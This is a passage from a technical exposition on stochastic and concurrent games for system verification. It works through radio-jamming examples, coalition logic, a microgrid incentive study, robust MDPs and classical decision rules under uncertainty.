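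A small example in the paper shows the effect of the missing detail. A point lies in a rectangle 4 units long and 2 units high. The controller can shift it by up to 1 unit in each direction, noise adds an error of up to 0.1, and the goal is to bring the point into the right half. A controller that keeps moving the point to the right, and away from the upper and lower edges, succeeds within three steps. But if the game divides the rectangle only into left and right halves, a hostile player 2 can put the point back at the far left after every move, so the controller never succeeds, while a helpful player 2 can put it next to the border with the right half, so the controller succeeds at once. The game is therefore too coarse to determine whether the controller can succeed from the left half.

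The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game with player 2 as an enemy. If player 1 wins almost surely from a region, every point in that region is a good starting state. The true position is only one of the positions that player 2 could have chosen.
2. Solve the game with player 2 as a helper. If the two together can't win almost surely from a region, no point in it is a good starting state. The helper can shift the system around within its region at every step, which no real controller can do, and even that isn't enough.
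3. Divide the remaining regions into smaller ones, build a new game and start again.

In the rectangle, the solutions suggest cutting up the strip within 0.9 of the border, because a full move to the right from there crosses the border whatever the noise. Solving the next game can then identify pieces of this strip as good starting states.

A decision about a region is final, so the user can stop after any round with a partial but correct answer. The procedure may run forever. In another example, the point starts anywhere in a square with sides of 3 units and has to reach the central square, which has sides of 1 unit. The controller can move it by up to 1.5 units in each direction, and the noise can be as large as 0.5, so the only safe input aims exactly at the centre. That input is different for every starting point, so no finite set of regions can capture it.

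Chance remains necessary. Svoreňová and colleagues point out that modelling the system as a 2-player game, without chance, could wrongly rule out good starting states because of behaviour that has probability zero in the real system, such as an endless run of bad luck.

In Svoreňová and colleagues' case study, the state is a position between −5 and 5 and a speed between −3 and 3. The controller can change the speed by up to 1 per step, and has to bring both position and speed to between −1 and 1. The initial game had 13 states and 27 actions. After three rounds of refinement it had 250 states and 2,724 actions, and the computing time grew from 3 seconds to 56 minutes. A specialised algorithm found the good starting states in about a second, but it doesn't produce a controller and works only when the goal is to reach a target. The case study shows that the method works on a two-dimensional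 problem with a simple goal. Svoreňová and colleagues expect their version to be too slow for harder goals, such as patrolling an area indefinitely.

### Bounds on probabilities

The two readings can also give bounds on a probability, whereas Svoreňová and colleagues need only a yes or no answer. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker developed this approach for MDPs that are too large to solve directly. The modeller merges similar states to form a game in which one player chooses which of the merged states the system is really in, and the other chooses the action. If the player who chooses the action wants to reach a target, solving the game with the players as opponents gives a lower bound on the best probability of reaching it in the original MDP, and solving it with them as partners gives an upper bound.

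For example, suppose a link delivers a message with probability 0.9 on the first attempt and 0.6 on every later one, and after each failure the sender can again retry with probability ½. From the second attempt on, the probability of eventual delivery is y = 0.6 + 0.2y, so y = 0.75. From the first attempt, the probability is 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.9375.

Suppose the modeller merges the state before the first attempt with the state before later ones. An opponent would treat every attempt as a later one, which gives a delivery probability of 0.75, and a partner would treat every attempt as the first, which gives 0.947. The true probability lies between these bounds, so the link meets a required probability of 0.7 but not one of 0.95. The modeller has to separate the states again only for a requirement between the bounds, such as 0.9.

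The width of the interval shows how much precision was lost in the merging. A modeller who replaced the missing detail with guessed probabilities would get a single number and no indication of how far off it might be.

### A coalition against everyone else

Many systems have more than two decision-makers. Chen and colleagues analyse them with a logic called rPATL (Probabilistic Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Rewards), in which users can ask what a group of players can achieve together. For instance, the formula

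⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F goal]

means that players 1 and 3 have strategies that reach the goal with probability at least 0.5, whatever the other players do. The letter F stands for "eventually".

To check such a formula, the software turns the system into a 2½-player game. It gives the coalition members' states to player 1 and the other players' states to player 2, and leaves the chance process unchanged, so the same value equations apply.

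In an example with three players, player 1 can make a move that passes the play to player 2 or player 3 with equal odds. Player 3 can go to the goal or refuse to. Player 2 can pass the play to player 3 or hold on to it forever. Players 1 and 3 together can guarantee a probability of 0.5 of reaching the goal, because they succeed whenever the play goes straight to player 3. Players 1 and 2 can guarantee nothing, since player 3 can refuse. All three together can reach the goal with certainty. Because the game is determined, the result for players 1 and 3 also means that player 2 alone can't push the probability below 0.5.

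The players outside the coalition may have different aims and may not know of each other. Treating them as one opponent gives the coalition a value it can guarantee whatever their aims are. But that value doesn't predict what will happen, because people who pursue their own interests rarely do the greatest possible harm to someone else.

### An electricity scheme that rewards cheating

Chen and colleagues applied the method to a scheme by Hildmann and Saffre for sharing electricity in a neighbourhood. At each step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a task to run, such as a load of laundry. A task lasts one to four steps, and its cost at each step equals the number of tasks running, so three simultaneous tasks cost 3 each and 9 in total.

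Each household is supposed to start its task if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise to start it only with an agreed probability. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, a page by the developers of the software used in the study, gives the model's limit as 1.5, so a household may start freely only when nothing else is running. Simulations by Hildmann and Saffre had shown that this rule reduces peak demand and total cost if everyone follows it.

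Chen and colleagues modelled three days of 16 steps each. The daily demand curve sets the probability that a household has a task, and chance also determines whom the manager contacts and how long tasks last. Households choose whether to obey the limit. Šimaitis lists the size of the models and the starting probability that works best if everyone obeys.

| Households | States in the game | Best starting probability above the limit |
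|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,302 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33,528 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 178,272 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 743,904 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues then calculated how much value a coalition could guarantee its members if they were free to ignore the limit. A household's value at each step is the number of tasks it is running divided by their cost. Single households and small coalitions could guarantee more per member than larger coalitions. A household therefore has a reason to break the rule, which simulations of obedient households could not have revealed. Once the manager could cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit, the incentives reversed, and full cooperation became the best option.

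The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the sources measure a coalition's value in different ways. In the article, Chen and colleagues add up its members' values. In the model that PRISM published, a coalition gets the value of a single task at each step, even if several members are running tasks. Dividing this smaller total by the number of members makes large coalitions look worse than the article's formula would. But the measure can't fully explain the result, which reversed once the manager could cancel tasks.

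### What the coalition has to know

A figure based on cautious assumptions about the opponents can still overstate what the coalition can achieve. Chen and colleagues also studied networks of three to five sensors that have to agree on the best of three targets. They treated the sensors outside the designer's control, such as faulty ones, as a single opponent, and calculated how quickly the others could get the network to agree. The network still reached the right decision in good time when the designer had lost control of a few sensors.

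This calculation assumes that the working sensors have information about which sensors are faulty and can adapt to them. Real sensors may lack this information, so Chen and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds on how well the network can perform.

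## Two players and chance, moving at the same time

In the turn-based radio game, the jammer sees which channel the sender is using before it jams one. If the message takes less time to send than the jammer needs to detect a signal, the jammer has to pick a channel without knowing which one the sender is using. The two players then choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, so the game is concurrent.

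In *Concurrent Reachability Games* (1998), de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman call the turn-based model "naive" because, in realistic models, a computer system and its environment choose their moves independently. The concurrent model doesn't require them to choose at the same instant. It also fits distributed systems in which each side's move stays hidden until the combined effect appears.

### The definition and its special cases

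In Chatterjee and Henzinger's notation, a concurrent stochastic game has these parts:

- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set A of moves;
- for each state s, the moves Γ₁(s) that player 1 can make there and the moves Γ₂(s) that player 2 can make, with at least one move for each;
- a function δ, where δ(s, a, b)(t) is the probability that the game goes from s to t if player 1 makes move a and player 2 makes move b.

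In every state, both players pick a move at the same time, and the pair of moves determines the probability distribution over the next state. The radio game now needs only three states ("start", "delivered" and "lost") instead of nine. The two middle states of the turn-based graph are no longer needed, because they showed the jammer which channel the sender had picked.

Restricting the players' choices turns this game into the simpler models.

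| Restriction | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| In each state, at least one player has only a single move | Turn-based 2½-player game |
| The same player has only a single move in every state | 1½-player game (MDP) |
| Both players have only a single move in every state | Markov chain |
| Each pair of moves leads to one certain successor | Concurrent game without chance |

Shapley's 1953 games were already of this general kind, sometimes called competitive Markov decision processes. Gimbert's 2011 lecture slides for computer scientists, *Stochastic Games*, list Shapley's games under "Stochastic games for economists".

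### A matrix in every state

Suppose that player 1 wants to reach a target and that the values v(t) of all states are known. In state s, the players then face a table with a row for each move of player 1 and a column for each move of player 2. The entry for moves a and b is player 1's chance of success after those moves:

M_s(a, b) = Σ_t δ(s, a, b)(t) · v(t).

A table like this is a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column at the same time, and player 1 receives the entry where they meet. The value of the matrix, val(M), is the highest average entry that player 1 can guarantee by choosing a row at random with suitable odds. The values of the whole game satisfy

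v(s) = val(M_s)

in every state outside the target. If player 2 has a single move, the matrix has one column and its value is the largest entry. If player 1 has a single move, the value is the smallest entry, and if neither has a choice, it is the only entry, an average over the next states. The maximum, minimum and average in the turn-based equations are therefore three cases of one rule.

Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, a thesis on software for concurrent games, computes the value of a matrix by linear programming. If z_ij is the entry in row i and column j, the program looks for row probabilities x₁, …, x_l that make the number v as large as possible, subject to

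v ≤ x₁ · z_1j + … + x_l · z_lj for every column j.

The right-hand side is player 1's average result when player 2 picks column j. Checking single columns is enough, because if player 2 mixes columns at random, the result is only an average of the single-column results. A mirror-image program finds the lowest average result that player 2 can hold player 1 to. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two programs have the same optimal value, so it doesn't matter which player announces its odds first.

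The matrix entries depend on the values of later states, and possibly on the value of s itself if the game can return there. Value iteration handles this dependence as it does in turn-based games. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) reports that PRISM-games solves one linear program for each state in each iteration.

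### Solving the radio game

Let the sender use channel A with probability p. The message then gets through with probability

- 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.3p if the jammer jams A;
- 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p if the jammer jams B.

As p rises, the first number falls and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, which is at p = 0.4, where both are 0.48. If the jammer jams A with probability 0.7, the sender gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.48 on channel A and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48 on channel B. The sender can guarantee 0.48 and the jammer can prevent anything better, so the value of the game is 0.48.

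The sender uses A with probability only 0.4, although A is the better choice against both a fair coin and a jammer who sees the channel. If the sender used A more often, the jammer would do best by jamming A every time. At 0.4, the jammer does equally well with either channel, so it gains nothing by favoring one.

If the sender can again retry with probability ½, and x is the probability of eventual delivery, each entry p becomes

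p + (1 − p) · ½x = ½x + (1 − ½x) · p.

This formula applies the same scaling and shift to all four entries, so the best probabilities are still 0.4 for the sender and 0.7 for the jammer. The value satisfies x = 0.48 + 0.52 × ½x = 0.48 + 0.26x, so x = 0.48/0.74, or about 0.65.

The outcome against an enemy thus depends on who knows what.

| What the two sides see | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
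| The jammer sees the sender's choice | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| The sender sees the jammer's choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The value of the concurrent game lies between the values of the two turn-based versions. A designer who doesn't know whether the jammer can listen first can safely use the value in the top row. If the designer uses the middle row and the jammer can see the channel, a sender who uses A with probability 0.4 gets only 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is less than the 0.3 from always using A.

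There is also a price for treating a broken transmitter as an enemy. If the transmitter drowns out each channel half the time, a sender with the cautious odds still gets 0.48, whereas always using A would give 0.6. The cautious sender gives up 0.12 for protection that it doesn't need. If the transmitter happened to drown out A seven times in ten, it would do as much damage as the best enemy, and the sender would get 0.48 whatever it did. (If its odds were known only within a range, nature would be partly strategic, which calls for a different model.)

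### Why the players now have to randomise

In a turn-based game, a fixed list of moves is good enough for reaching a target. In the concurrent radio game, a sender with a fixed choice can guarantee only 0.3, because the guarantee must hold against every jammer, including one that happens to pick the sender's channel each time. If the sender instead tosses a coin at the moment of play, the jammer can't prepare a response, even if it knows the odds, because it can't predict the result.

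*Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007), the journal version of the same paper by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, describes a snowball game in which tossing coins raises player 1's guaranteed probability of winning from 0 to 1. In each round, player 1 throws a snowball at the left or right window while player 2 stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play another round. Without coin tosses, player 1 can't guarantee a hit, because player 2 has a sequence of moves that dodges any fixed sequence of throws. If player 1 chooses the window with a fair coin, each throw hits with probability ½ whatever player 2 does, so player 1 eventually hits with probability 1.

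Players do not need coin tosses in every matrix. If channel B delivered with probability 0.25 instead of 0.6 when the jammer jams A, channel A would be better against both of the jammer's moves. The sender would then always use A and the jammer would always jam it, giving a value of 0.3. Coin tosses help only if no entry is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. A matrix with one row or one column always has such an entry, so players in turn-based games do not need coin tosses.

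Santos analyses a jamming problem in which the best strategy is random in some situations but not in others. Each of four radio channels is either idle or occupied, and switches between the two with probability 0.75 from one time slot to the next. These random changes are the half player's moves. The user can send on channels 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker can jam one of channels 2, 3 and 4. Both know which channels were idle in the previous slot.

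With two slots, and the aim of delivering at least one message, the user mostly sends on channel 1, which the attacker can't jam. The user switches to channels 2 and 3 when both will probably be idle and channel 1 will probably be occupied. Channel 1 then works with probability 0.25, while choosing between the other two by a fair coin toss succeeds with probability ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, because the attacker can jam only one of them. If only channel 2 is likely to be idle, the attacker can jam it more often. The best mix of channels 2 and 3 then guarantees less than 0.19, so the user does better on channel 1.

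In a second case study, a defender chooses which detection library to run while an attacker chooses an attack. If the defender chooses the wrong library, the attack may compromise the system, with a probability of 0.2 in one scenario and 0.8 in another. The best defence is again to choose at random, favouring the library that has at least some success against both attacks. As Santos points out, neither case makes much sense if the players take turns. An attacker who could see the library would choose an attack that it cannot detect, and one who could see the channel would jam it.

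A player may need to randomise for only part of a game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues study a protocol in which three users share a channel and packets sent at the same time tend to collide. One user wants to deliver a packet before a deadline, and the other two work together to stop it. At first the user chooses at random when to send. It stops randomising and sends once the others have sent their packets, or when the deadline is so close that waiting would mean missing it. The model also includes chance events that no player controls. A packet sent alone can fail, and after a failure the protocol makes the user wait for a random number of slots.

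A controller that randomises needs random numbers that its opponent can't predict. If the jammer can work out the sender's next draw, the game is turn-based again, and the sender's odds fall from 0.4 back to 0.24.

### A value that no strategy reaches

The radio game has an exact best strategy, but some concurrent games have none. De Alfaro and colleagues show this with the game hide-or-run. Player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home. Player 2 has one snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs, and at the same moment player 2 waits or throws.

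| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | They play another round | Player 1 is safe and can go home |
| Player 1 runs | Player 1 gets home | The snowball hits and player 1 loses |

Suppose player 1 runs with probability p in every round. If player 2 never throws, player 1 almost surely runs at some point and gets home. If player 2 throws, the snowball hits only if player 1 is still behind the hill and runs in that round, which has a probability of at most p. Player 1 therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p. With p = 0.01 that is 0.99, and a smaller p brings it as close to 1 as player 1 likes, so the value of the game is 1.

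Yet no strategy gets player 1 home with probability 1. If player 1 never runs as long as player 2 keeps waiting, player 2 can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which player 1 might run, and if player 2 throws in that round, the snowball hits with positive probability.

Value iteration shows how slowly player 1's chance of getting home improves as more rounds are allowed. If the chance is v when one fewer round remains, the matrix for the current round has the entries v and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and its value is 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, this gives ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. With n rounds, player 1 can get home with probability n/(n + 1), and should run in the first round with probability 1/(n + 1). A chance of 0.99 requires 99 rounds, and 0.999 requires 999.

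When the number of rounds is unlimited, v is 1, and the only way to guarantee 1 in the matrix is to hide with probability 1. But a player who hides in every round may never get home. Waiting can also tie with acting in MDPs, where the player avoids the problem by choosing to act. Here, running carries a risk that hiding doesn't, so the player has no equally good move to switch to.

De Alfaro and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of winning.

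| | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What player 1 can achieve | The target on every possible play | The target with probability 1 | The target with any probability below 1 |
| Time to reach the target | Below a fixed limit | No fixed limit, but a finite average | No fixed limit and no finite average |
| Example of a game that just qualifies | Walking through an open door | Throwing at the windows | Hide-or-run |

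In turn-based games without chance, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are the same. Adding chance separates sure from almost-sure winning, as when a sender keeps retrying over a lossy link, but almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide in turn-based games. In concurrent games all three differ, even without chance. Which states are winning in each sense depends only on which transitions are impossible, possible or certain, so a modeller who only needs to find these states doesn't have to estimate the half player's probabilities.

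A limit-sure win is weaker than a value of 1 suggests, because it depends on unlimited patience. Suppose that whenever player 1 hides and player 2 waits, it gets dark with probability d, and player 1 then loses. The value equation becomes

x = 1/(2 − (1 − d)x),

and its solution is x = 1/(1 + √d). A chance of darkness of only 1 in 100 lowers the value from 1 to about 0.91. An exact best strategy now exists, because waiting has a cost: player 1 runs with probability 1/11, or about 0.09, in each round. An engineer who finds a value of 1 in a concurrent game should therefore check whether it survives a small chance of running out of time.

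The same formula gives 2 − √2, or about 0.59, for d = ½. This value is irrational, even though every probability in the game is a simple fraction. *Randomness for Free* uses such values to show that no translation into turn-based games with rational probabilities can preserve the values of all concurrent games, because those turn-based games always have rational values.

Hide-or-run becomes harder in a variant described by Chatterjee and Henzinger, in which player 1 must repeat the trip forever. If every trip carried the same risk, the snowball would eventually hit. Player 1 can keep the total risk below 1% by accepting 0.5% on the first trip and halving the risk on each later one. This requires counting the trips, which no finite memory can do forever. If player 1's memory is finite, player 2 can ensure that the trips almost surely end. In a turn-based game with the same objective, player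 1 would need no memory.

### Replacing chance with two opponents

In the window game, two opponents can produce a random result even though the rules involve no chance. In a single round, player 1 hits with probability ½, and neither player can change that alone. *Randomness for Free* generalizes this into a method for removing the half player from concurrent games.

Suppose that chance moves from some state to one of n successors, s₀ to s_{n−1}, with equal probability. The method replaces this chance move by having each player secretly pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The game then moves to the successor whose index is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by n (the sum modulo n). For example, if n = 4 and the players pick 2 and 3, the game moves to s₁.

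| | Player 2 picks 0 | Picks 1 | Picks 2 | Picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| Picks 1 | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ |
| Picks 2 | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ |
| Picks 3 | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |

Every successor appears exactly once in each row and each column, so if player 1 picks a number uniformly at random, each successor has probability ¼ whatever player 2 picks. Player 1 can play as in the original game everywhere else and do at least as well. Player 2 can force the uniform draw in the same way, so player 1 can't do better either. The new game therefore has the same value as the original and has no chance moves.

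Unequal probabilities need only a larger table. A delivery probability of 0.3 can be modeled by having both players pick a number from 0 to 9 at the same time. The message gets through if the last digit of the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and is lost otherwise. Replacing all four delivery probabilities this way turns the concurrent radio game into one with no half player and the same value of 0.48.

The method works only if neither player sees the other's number before picking. If player 2 saw player 1's number first, it could choose the successor. No other method could simulate chance in turn-based games where both players see everything. Without chance, one player can win such a game surely, so its value is 0 or 1, whereas a game that ends with a single coin toss has the value ½. The method also fails in a 1½-player game, because one player would pick both numbers.

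The method depends on secrecy, and simultaneous choice is only one way to get it. In a turn-based game where player 1 can't see everything, player 2 can pick a number first, and player 1 can then add another without knowing the first. *Randomness for Free* proves that this also works, and that simultaneous moves in general can be replaced in the same way, by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other.

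Hidden information also creates a difficulty. Two fair coin tosses can produce a probability of 1/3 if three of the four results are assigned to outcomes and the fourth restarts the draw. A probability of 1/4 always needs exactly two tosses. A player who isn't supposed to know which of the two draws is taking place could find out by counting tosses, since only the 1/3 draw can need a third. The proof avoids this by using the same n for all draws, here 12. That can make the new game exponentially larger than the old one, whereas games in which both players see everything grow only moderately.

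The players now supply the randomness in these games themselves, so the method can work only where they have a reason to randomise. *Randomness for Free* finds that chance can be removed from exactly those classes of games in which randomised strategies are stronger than deterministic ones.

### What the half player is still for

The result means that a theorem about concurrent games without chance often covers those with chance as well. Results about how hard the games are to solve also carry over. Although the analysis can do without random transitions, *Randomness for Free* notes that they "may be essential for modeling appropriate stochastic reactive systems".

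One reason is that the replacement preserves the game's value only when the players are opponents. A designer may also want to know the sender's best result with a helpful second party, which is 0.9 in the original game. In the version without chance, two partners could agree on numbers that add up to 0 and deliver every message. This would raise the upper bound to 1, even though cooperation cannot stop static from destroying a message.

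The replacement also requires the sender to pick a random number at every simulated draw to keep its 0.48. If it always picked 0, the jammer would decide every delivery and no message would arrive. A real sender never makes such a pick, and static is random whatever the sender does.

Finally, the delivery probabilities can be tested. An engineer can send a thousand messages on channel A while the jammer is jamming it, count how many arrive, and correct the 0.3 if it is wrong. In the version without chance, the same information is encoded in the layout of a table of imaginary picks, and no experiment on the radio corresponds to a pick. The half player marks which part of the result depends on nobody's choice, which is a fact about the radio even where the value can be calculated without the half player.

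## Nature with limited freedom to choose the probabilities

A half player moves by known odds, but engineers rarely know them exactly. They estimate the odds from limited observations or borrow them from a similar system. Zhong and Ye (2026) warn in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision* that a plan that is best for the estimated odds can do badly if the true odds differ. In the radio example, the sender should use channel A if the broken transmitter drowns it out less than 70% of the time, and channel B if more often, so an estimate on the wrong side of 70% leads the sender to choose the wrong channel.

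The sender could treat the transmitter as an enemy, which requires no probabilities but ignores whatever the engineer knows about the transmitter. In models between these extremes, nature chooses the probabilities, but only within limits. These models grew out of an older problem in decision theory, that of how to choose when the probabilities are completely unknown.

### Choosing without any odds

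Suppose the sender knows that the transmitter drowns out one channel at a time, but has no idea how often it picks A.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described problems of this kind as zero-sum games in which nature chooses the true probability distribution and an experimenter chooses a decision rule. The experimenter's expected loss depends on both choices. Wald's rule is to pick the option whose worst case is best. It is now called maximin, but the book calls it minimax because Wald counted losses. For the sender, this rule gives the same answer as the concurrent game, which is to use A with probability 0.4. The message then gets through with probability 0.48 whichever channel is jammed.

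The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy rule in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had in mind situations with too little evidence to assign any probabilities. Each option gets the score

α · (best case) + (1 − α) · (worst case),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the chooser's optimism. Wald's rule is the special case α = 0. In the radio example, a sender with α below 0.3 uses the same cautious mixture as Wald's, while one with α above 0.3 always uses A.

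A third rule, due to Leonard Savage, minimises regret, the gap between the actual result and the best one possible in the circumstances. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. A fourth rule, usually credited to Laplace, gives every possibility the same probability.

| Rule | Probability of using A | Delivery if A is jammed | Delivery if B is jammed |
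|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (maximin) | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Savage (least regret) | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Hurwicz with α = ½ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Laplace (equal odds) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Nothing about the radio determines which of these rules is right, so mathematicians asked which general principles each rule obeys. Milnor compared the rules this way in *Games Against Nature* (1951), and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) credits him with finding a set of conditions that leads to Hurwicz's rule.

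Hurwicz had already proved something about a larger class of rules, starting from four conditions that look harmless:

1. Preferences are consistent: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
2. An option that does at least as well in every state of the world is at least as good, and one that does better in every state is better.
3. It doesn't matter which state has which result.
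4. If the options under comparison don't distinguish between two states, counting those states as one changes nothing.

Together, these conditions imply that only the best and worst cases can matter. Suppose there are three states, and write an option as its list of delivery probabilities. By condition 3, (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) is as good as (0.9, 0.9, 0.2). Both (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) have equal probabilities in the first two states, so condition 4 allows us to merge those states. This leaves (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), which are equally good by condition 3. So (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) is as good as (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), and by condition 2 every option (0.2, x, 0.9) with x between 0.2 and 0.9 is as good as both.

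Hurwicz's rule and Wald's both rank a channel with delivery probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 equal to one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. This is hard to accept, because the first channel is never worse and is much better in one state. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this case to argue against condition 4. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes weighting every result, from worst to best, which solves the problem as long as no weight is zero.

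But dropping condition 4 can make the answer depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Under the equal-odds rule, for example, counting "jams A with a strong signal" and "jams A with a weak signal" as separate states raises the chance that A is jammed from ½ to ⅔, although the sender has learned nothing.

### A range of odds instead of none

People usually know something about the odds without knowing them exactly. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment about such cases that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

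No single probability explains these preferences. A person who prefers the first urn for both colours would have to think that black and red each have a probability below ½ in the second urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person considers a set C of probability distributions possible, and judges each bet by the worst of them. If u measures how much the person values each result, an option f is worth

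min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the average under the distribution P. Someone who thinks that the second urn has between 40 and 60 black balls would value a bet on black at $40, because there may be only 40 black balls, and a bet on red at $40 as well, because there may be only 40 red ones. Both are worth less than the $50 average from the first urn. (This assumes that the person values money in proportion to its amount.)

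Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five conditions, three of which are standard. The fourth is that mixing two options with the same sure result, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For instance, tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red in the second urn wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains. The sender's mixture of channels also hedges against not knowing which channel will fail.

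The set C can describe what a person believes, or it can list the distributions that are possible given the facts, as in a statistical problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their conditions imply Wald's rule on the second reading. If C contains only one distribution, the formula reduces to the ordinary average that a half player produces.

### Planning for the worst without suspecting nature

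Wald saw that nature, unlike an opponent in a game, doesn't want the experimenter to lose. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who doesn't know nature's choice to act as though nature were such an opponent.

One reason to do so is that a worst-case guarantee, like the earlier one against every possible scheduler, doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

When the cautious bettor values both bets on the second urn at $40, the two figures come from different distributions in C, and each is the least that one bet could be worth on average. The figures don't describe what the bettor expects, since the bettor can't believe that black and red each have a probability of 0.4 and doesn't suspect that the balls change colour after the bet.

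A maximin choice can also match the choice of someone with an ordinary belief about the probabilities. In Wald's scheme, nature's best strategy corresponds to the "least favorable" distribution, which in the radio example jams channel A with probability 0.7. A sender who believed that a broken transmitter jammed the channels with exactly these odds would be content with the cautious mixture, since both channels would deliver with probability 0.48.

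None of this proves that people should use maximin. Someone who cares about the average over many unimportant messages may reasonably reject uncertainty aversion. Wald also thought game theory was still useful to people who reject this caution, because it helps identify decision rules that no other rule beats or equals in every case.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, the modeller replaces the fixed distribution for each state and action with an uncertainty set of distributions from which nature may choose. Lecture slides from PRISM distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such a model. Aleatoric uncertainty, the only kind in an ordinary MDP, is about the result of a random draw, such as the toss of a coin known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty is about the probabilities themselves, such as whether the coin is fair.

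If U(s, α) is the uncertainty set for action α in state s, the highest probability of reaching a target that the player can guarantee satisfies

x_s = max over α in Act(s) of min over P in U(s, α) of Σ_t P(t) · x_t.

This is the optimality equation for an MDP with a minimum added. The player picks the best action, nature picks the worst allowed distribution for it, and chance draws the next state from that distribution. Zhong and Ye's version discounts rewards and lets nature choose the reward as well as the distribution.

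The simplest uncertainty set gives an interval for each transition, such as "this message arrives with probability between 0.85 and 0.95", and a model with such intervals is called an interval MDP. Zhong and Ye list other kinds of set. One limits the total probability that nature may move away from an estimated distribution. Another, based on the Wasserstein distance, also takes into account how far nature moves it, so moving probability between two neighbouring positions of a robot uses less of the limit than moving it between two distant ones.

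When the probabilities are limited to intervals, nature can find its worst choice without trying every distribution. It gives each next state its minimum probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the state worst for the player and moving to the next worst when a state reaches its maximum. Suppose an attempt can end in delivery (value 1, probability 0.5 to 0.7), another try (value 0.75, probability 0.2 to 0.4) or loss (value 0, probability 0.1 to 0.2). The minimum probabilities add up to 0.8. Nature gives 0.1 of the remaining 0.2 to loss, which is then at its maximum, and the other 0.1 to another try. The player's expected value is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725.

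A robust MDP is therefore a turn-based 2½-player game in which nature is player 2. If intervals or other linear limits define the uncertainty sets, nature only needs to choose among the corners of each set, because an average is lowest at a corner. So the earlier environment, which set a link's loss rate to 0.1 or 0.4, can do as much harm as one that may choose any rate from 0.1 to 0.4.

The size of the uncertainty sets determines how much freedom nature has. Nature is a half player when each set contains only one distribution. If each set contains every distribution over the next states, nature is a full opponent that can pick the next state itself.

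### A jammer that is hostile one time in five

Suppose an engineer knows that the transmitter drowns out channel A with a probability q between 0.4 and 0.6. Channel A then delivers with probability 0.9 − 0.6q and channel B with probability 0.2 + 0.4q. The worst case for A is q = 0.6, which gives 0.54, and the worst case for B is q = 0.4, which gives 0.36. The sender should therefore use A, and the value is 0.54.

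This value lies between the 0.6 against a fair coin and the 0.3 against an enemy who sees the channel. In fact it is a weighted average of the two:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Limited freedom to choose the probabilities is equivalent to full freedom for part of the time. Suppose the second party tosses a fair coin to decide whether to jam A on 80% of attempts and does as it likes on the other 20%. It then jams A with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It can produce any probability in between by choosing how often to jam A in the free 20%, so this model is equivalent to one in which it picks a probability from [0.4, 0.6] directly.

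The engineer can interpret the width of the interval as the share of attempts on which the second party is hostile, provided that chance decides which attempts those are. A jammer that could choose to attack only the most important messages would be a full opponent on those messages.

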